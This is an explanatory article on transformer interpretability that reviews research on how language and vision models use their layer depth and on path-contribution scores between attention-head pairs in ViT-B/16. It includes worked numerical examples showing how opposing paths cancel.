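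| Model with 64 layers | HellaSwag | GSM8K | AIME24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 43 | 46 | 46 |
| Reasoning-trained version | 42 | 42 | 46 |

The change comes at almost the same layer on AIME24, a set of difficult school competition problems, as on the easier tests. Reasoning training doesn't delay it either. Hu and colleagues suggest that models trained this way reason better because they use more text, not because they compute more deeply for each token. They acknowledge that their measures can be unstable. By another measure, the effective depth of one small model was 20 on HellaSwag, 1 on GSM8K and 24 on AIME24.

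Differences are easier to see between tokens than between whole problems. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) studied four older models using simple decoders that other researchers had trained. Each layer had its own decoder, which estimated the model's final prediction from the residual stream at that layer. In Pythia-6.9B, which has 32 layers, more than 75% of the top guesses after the first layer were among the ten most common tokens, and about 80% of those guesses later changed. Words such as "the" became the top prediction around layer 5 on average, but nouns, verbs and adjectives took until about layer 20. When a fact took three tokens to state, the first token emerged around layer 27, the second around layer 20 and the third around layer 12.

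These figures put only an upper limit on path order. If the decoder can read a token after layer 5, no path to that point has gone through more than five heads. But a token that first becomes readable at layer 27 could still come from a single head in that layer that moved content straight from an embedding. The decoder is also trained separately, so the model itself may not be able to use the information in that form that early.

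Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* that earlier tests missed differences between problems because they defined difficulty too loosely and averaged over many tokens. Their own test uses short family stories in which the model has to combine between two and ten relationships. It must answer with a single word, such as "grandson", so it can't write down intermediate steps.

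In most of the smaller models, the answer developed similarly across the layers for easy and hard stories. In several larger ones, including Llama 3.1 8B and the reasoning-trained Phi-4-Reasoning, the correct answer began to emerge several layers earlier for easy stories. The researchers also changed one relationship in a story, then restored the original residual stream at one position and layer to find which tokens held the information at that layer. In longer stories, the information generally began spreading to other tokens at earlier layers. These tests used up to 30 stories per setting, and the effects varied between models.

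Training on the task made the pattern clearer. When Curth and colleagues retrained all the weights of GPT-2 and Pythia models, answers to longer stories emerged in later layers, especially in the larger models. Information about one relationship also passed through the tokens of later relationships before reaching the answer. This suggests that it moved through at least two heads in succession, although an intermediate token could also affect the answer by changing where a later head attends. The retrained models lost their general language ability and did worse on stories longer than those in their training data. When the researchers made only limited changes to the attention weights, the models kept their language ability and could handle longer stories, but their answers emerged at similar depths regardless of story length.

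Csordás and colleagues had found something similar in small models trained from scratch on arithmetic, which used more layers for later steps of a calculation. Fine-tuning Llama 3.2 3B on arithmetic barely changed where it processed most tokens. Transformers can therefore learn to use more layers for longer calculations, but pretraining on general text seems to encourage this only weakly.

A model can benefit from more depth than a normal run provides. *Skip a Layer or Loop It?* (2026) searched for sequences of skipped and repeated layers that led a model to the right answer. Harder maths problems more often needed such a sequence, and accuracy rose with the number of layers run. But the search selected sequences that worked, so it shows what the layers can do when some are skipped or repeated, not what they do in a normal run.

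*Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks* (2026) provides the most direct evidence that one result builds on another within a single run. The experimenters tested Llama 3.1 8B on a task about months. They isolated the part of the residual stream that depends on a combination of two inputs and the part that depends on all three together. The three-way part normally grows sharply around layer 18. When they removed the two-way part at layer 15 and let the model continue, the three-way part did not show this growth around layer 18 and stayed much weaker in the later layers. A later result therefore depended on an earlier one, contrary to the broad conclusion of Csordás and colleagues. The path order is still unknown because the test doesn't separate attention from MLPs, and an MLP could combine the results at one token without adding another head to the path.

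## Pairs of attention heads in a vision transformer

Removing or skipping layers in a Llama model doesn't show how many attention heads a signal has passed through, because each layer also contains an MLP. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* scores each path without removing anything, even when the path runs through non-linear MLP layers. The Stanford researchers applied the method to pairs of heads in ViT-B/16, a vision transformer with 12 blocks, each with 12 heads and an MLP. The model splits an image into patches, which serve as its tokens, and outputs a logit for each of 1,000 kinds of object.

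### A score for each path

By the chain rule, multiplying the derivatives of all the steps on a path gives the path's response to a very small change in the input. But a derivative at one point can miss the effect of a large change. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). As x goes from 0 to 2, f rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. Its derivative at 2 is zero, although the increase in x caused the whole rise.

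Their remedy, integrated gradients, starts from a neutral baseline input, moves in a straight line to the real input and adds up the derivatives on the way. Path Contribution does the same for each path. Let x be the real input, x′ the baseline, and A_l the activation at step l of the path. The path's score is

C_p = ∫₀¹ (∂A_L/∂A_(L−1)) … (∂A_1/∂A_0) (dA_0/dα) dα,

where α runs from 0 to 1 and the network's input is x′ + α(x − x′).

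For example, the neuron with a bias of −3 receives 2 from each of two paths and outputs 1. If both inputs are 0 at the baseline, its total input along the line, including the bias, is 4α − 3, so it is active only for the last quarter. Each path therefore scores 2 × 0.25 = 0.5, and the two scores add up to the output. Using only the slope at the real input would give each path 2, for a total of 4.

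The scores of all the paths add up to the change in output between the baseline and the real input, a property called completeness. It holds because, by the chain rule, the total derivative is a sum over paths. The score of any set of paths is the sum of its members' scores.

In an attention-only model with frozen attention patterns, the derivatives are constant, so a path's score is its term in the expansion, applied to the difference between input and baseline. With a baseline of 0, the paths in the two-head toy model score 1, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2. In ViT-B/16 the patterns are not frozen, so a head's derivative includes changes in where it attends. A head-to-head score therefore covers Q- and K-composition as well as V-composition.

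*Influence Patterns for Explaining Information Flow in BERT* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) had used the same quantity to search for one strong path from each input word to the prediction. Those paths took a skip connection about three times as often as an attention head. At that rate, a path through the six-layer model includes about 1.5 heads. The search built each path greedily, so it could miss the strongest one, and it left out the combined effect of the many weaker paths.

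### Scores and removals

A path's score usually differs from the effect of removing the path. The Stanford researchers illustrate this with a small network that computes a + b − ab. Two direct paths carry a and b to the output, and two more run through a unit that multiplies a and b. With a = b = 1 and a baseline of zero, the output is 1.

| Path | Score | Effect of removing it from the full network | Effect of adding it to an empty network |
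|---|---|---|---|
| a, direct | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| b, direct | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| a, through the product | −0.5 | −1 | 0 |
| b, through the product | −0.5 | −1 | 0 |
| Sum | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Removing either path through the product eliminates the whole product, so the sum of the removal effects includes it twice. Adding either path alone doesn't produce the product. The scores split it evenly between the two paths, and only the scores add up to the output. In this network, each score also equals the path's average effect over all combinations of the other paths, but that isn't true in general.

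The loss-based ablation of the two-layer language model differs in a second way, because it measures the loss instead of a logit.

Scores and removal effects can still agree closely. In a small network trained on handwritten digits, the Stanford researchers took the 16,384 paths from one neuron to an output and replaced the signals on all the positive paths with signals from a black image. The output changed by nearly the total of those paths' scores. The same held for the negative paths and for all the paths together. The researchers did not repeat this check on ViT-B/16.

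### Four groups of paths

Any choice of two blocks in ViT-B/16 divides the paths into four groups:

- **Stream–stream:** the path bypasses the heads in both blocks (1 combination).
- **Head–stream:** it uses a head only in the earlier block (12 combinations).
- **Stream–head:** it uses a head only in the later block (12 combinations).
- **Head–head:** it uses a head in each block (144 combinations).

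The researchers computed the scores for the logit of the correct class, using 50 validation images per class and the average ImageNet image as the baseline. They started with pill bottles and then added three randomly chosen classes: mailbags, tape players and convertibles. With 512 steps along the line from baseline to image, the sum of the scores was within 0.2% of the average change in the logit for pill bottles and within 1.1% for convertibles, the class with the largest error.

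They plotted the groups' sizes and described their order in words:

| Blocks | Classes | Groups with the largest contribution | Groups with positive and negative totals of similar size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 5 | all four | stream–stream and stream–head | head–head |
| 1 and 10 | pill bottle | stream–stream, with nearly all of the output | stream–head |
| 5 and 10 | pill bottle | head–stream | head–head and stream–head |

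The test of a fourth pair, blocks 3 and 9, also used pill bottles. Paths through a head in one block and the stream in the other contributed most. The head–head scores were small by comparison, and some were positive and some negative.

These groups don't correspond to path orders. A stream–stream path can go through heads in any of the other ten blocks, so its order can be anything from 0 to 10. If we ignore the MLPs, the group contains 13^10, or about 138 billion, paths. Only one of these is the direct path, and the average path goes through about nine heads. The totals also depend on which two blocks are chosen. When the blocks are 1 and 5 or 5 and 10, the paths in the largest group go through block 5's heads. When the blocks are 1 and 10, the grouping no longer separates out those heads, and much of their contribution is counted under stream–stream. The large stream–stream total is therefore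 no evidence that the model relies on short paths.

### Small totals made of opposing terms

The main finding is that the head–head group made a small net contribution at blocks 1 and 5 in all four classes. Some pairs of heads raised the logit of the correct class and others lowered it, and these positive and negative scores were similar in size, so they nearly cancelled.

The plotted totals understate the cancellation. The researchers averaged each pair's score over the 50 images before adding up the positive and negative scores, so a pair that scores +2 on half the images and −2 on the rest counts as zero. Each pair's score also combines all the paths through those two heads, and these paths may have opposite signs. Dividing the paths more finely can reveal more cancellation but never less. In the digit network, dividing a neuron's contribution into full paths, rather than only by its outgoing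 connections, made the ratio of gross to net contribution about three times as large.

An earlier method from the same group, described in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (Melander, Alaoui and colleagues, 2026), scored only single units. In the early layers of an image network without attention, channels with large positive contributions also tended to have large negative ones, but this link weakened with depth. A unit's score is the sum over all paths through it, so a score near zero could mean either that the paths are weak or that strong paths cancel.

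The Stanford researchers also report that the head–head contributions change sign between images of the same class. They split the 144 scores into an average and a few recurring patterns, whose coefficients were positive on some images and negative on others. But if the patterns describe deviations from the average, as is standard, each coefficient must average to zero over the images and therefore take both signs. For example, a pair whose score varies between 1 and 3 around an average of 2 deviates in both directions but is never negative. The coefficients show that the balance between pairs varies from image to image, but they are weaker evidence that individual pairs change sign.

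### Dropping an order whose terms cancel

Suppose five pairs of heads score +3, +2, −1.6, −1.6 and −1.6. The positive scores add up to 5 and the negative ones to −4.8, which leaves 0.2. Suppose also that all other paths contribute 10 and that removing a path subtracts its score.

| Head–head pairs kept | Output | Change |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 10.2 | none |
| None | 10.0 | −0.2 |
| Only the positive pairs | 15.0 | +4.8 |
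| Only the negative pairs | 5.2 | −5.0 |

Dropping all five pairs is almost harmless, although each has a score at least eight times the total. So an order can be safe to drop even if its terms are large. The small rise in loss when Elhage and colleagues removed all the virtual heads could mean that each head has little effect, or that many have large effects that offset each other.

The two strongest paths here have scores of +3 and +2. Keeping only those two gives an error of 4.8, which is 24 times the error from dropping the whole group. Selecting paths by size works only if the selection also preserves the balance between positive and negative scores.

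These numbers are invented, and the head–head scores in ViT-B/16 may be much smaller relative to the logit. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, measured a real case of cancellation in Pythia-410M, a language model. The model saw four labelled pairs of numbers and had to label a fifth by the same unstated rule. Wang identified eight heads that supported the correct label and six that opposed it, then replaced the outputs of these two groups with zeros on 500 new prompts.

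| Heads removed | Change in log-probability of the correct label relative to the wrong one (nats) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 54.6% |
| Supporting | −0.25 | 49.4% |
| Opposing | +0.29 | 61.4% |
| Both | 0.00 | 57.6% |

Removing both groups left the average unchanged but raised accuracy by three points, so the effects on individual prompts did not all cancel. The cancellation was less exact in the other five combinations of model and task, where removing both groups lowered the average by 0.13 to 0.78 nats. In this combination, replacing the heads' outputs with their averages instead of zeros also lowered the average, by 0.17 nats. Because Wang removed whole heads, the experiment demonstrates cancellation between heads but not within one path order.

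Removing some of a component's paths can do more damage than removing all of them. In *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024) studied a model that matches images to text. They replaced the contributions of all the MLP neurons in layer 9 with averages, but only on paths that then go through one later attention head and straight to the output. Accuracy on ImageNet fell to 29.6%. When they replaced the neurons' activations themselves, which affects every path from those neurons, accuracy was 52.3%. They attribute the difference to self-repair, in which later layers compensate for a missing signal. The neurons' other paths to the output seem to partly offset the ones through a single head, so removing only the single-head paths leaves that opposing effect in place.

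Removing terms without losing accuracy also doesn't show that those terms were small. In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) kept fewer than 10% of the connections between heads and MLPs in an ImageNet vision transformer and still recovered near-perfect accuracy on the class they were studying. They replaced the signals on the other connections with signals from a copy of the image with the object painted out. The model could recognize the class with all of those connections replaced at once, but some of them could still have had large effects that cancelled out. The connections that were kept can also form paths of many orders.

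### The baseline and the missing orders

A path's score depends on the baseline, because it measures the effect of changing the baseline to the actual input. A path that passes on an input of 1 unchanged scores +1 with a baseline of 0 and −1 with a baseline of 2. In the digit network, the totals of positive and negative scores hardly changed across four baselines, but on a few images the scores of nearly all the paths through the neuron changed sign. For ViT-B/16, the researchers report results for only one baseline, so it is unclear how much the balance of positive and negative scores in the head–head group depends on that choice.

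The experiment also covered only four of the 66 possible pairs of blocks and compared different pairs on only one class. A language model might divide its computation differently, since it predicts the next token at every position instead of giving one label to a whole image.

The same method could measure path order directly. Suppose that we multiply the gradient by a number t whenever it passes back through an attention head, and leave the rest of the calculation unchanged. A path through k heads then picks up a factor of t^k, and the total becomes

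C_0 + C_1 t + C_2 t² + … + C_12 t¹²,

where C_k is the combined score of all paths of order k. Repeating the calculation for 13 values of t would determine all 13 totals, including the paths through MLPs. The Stanford researchers did not calculate these totals, so their results for pairs of blocks don't show how much of the output comes from paths of order 0, 1 or 2.
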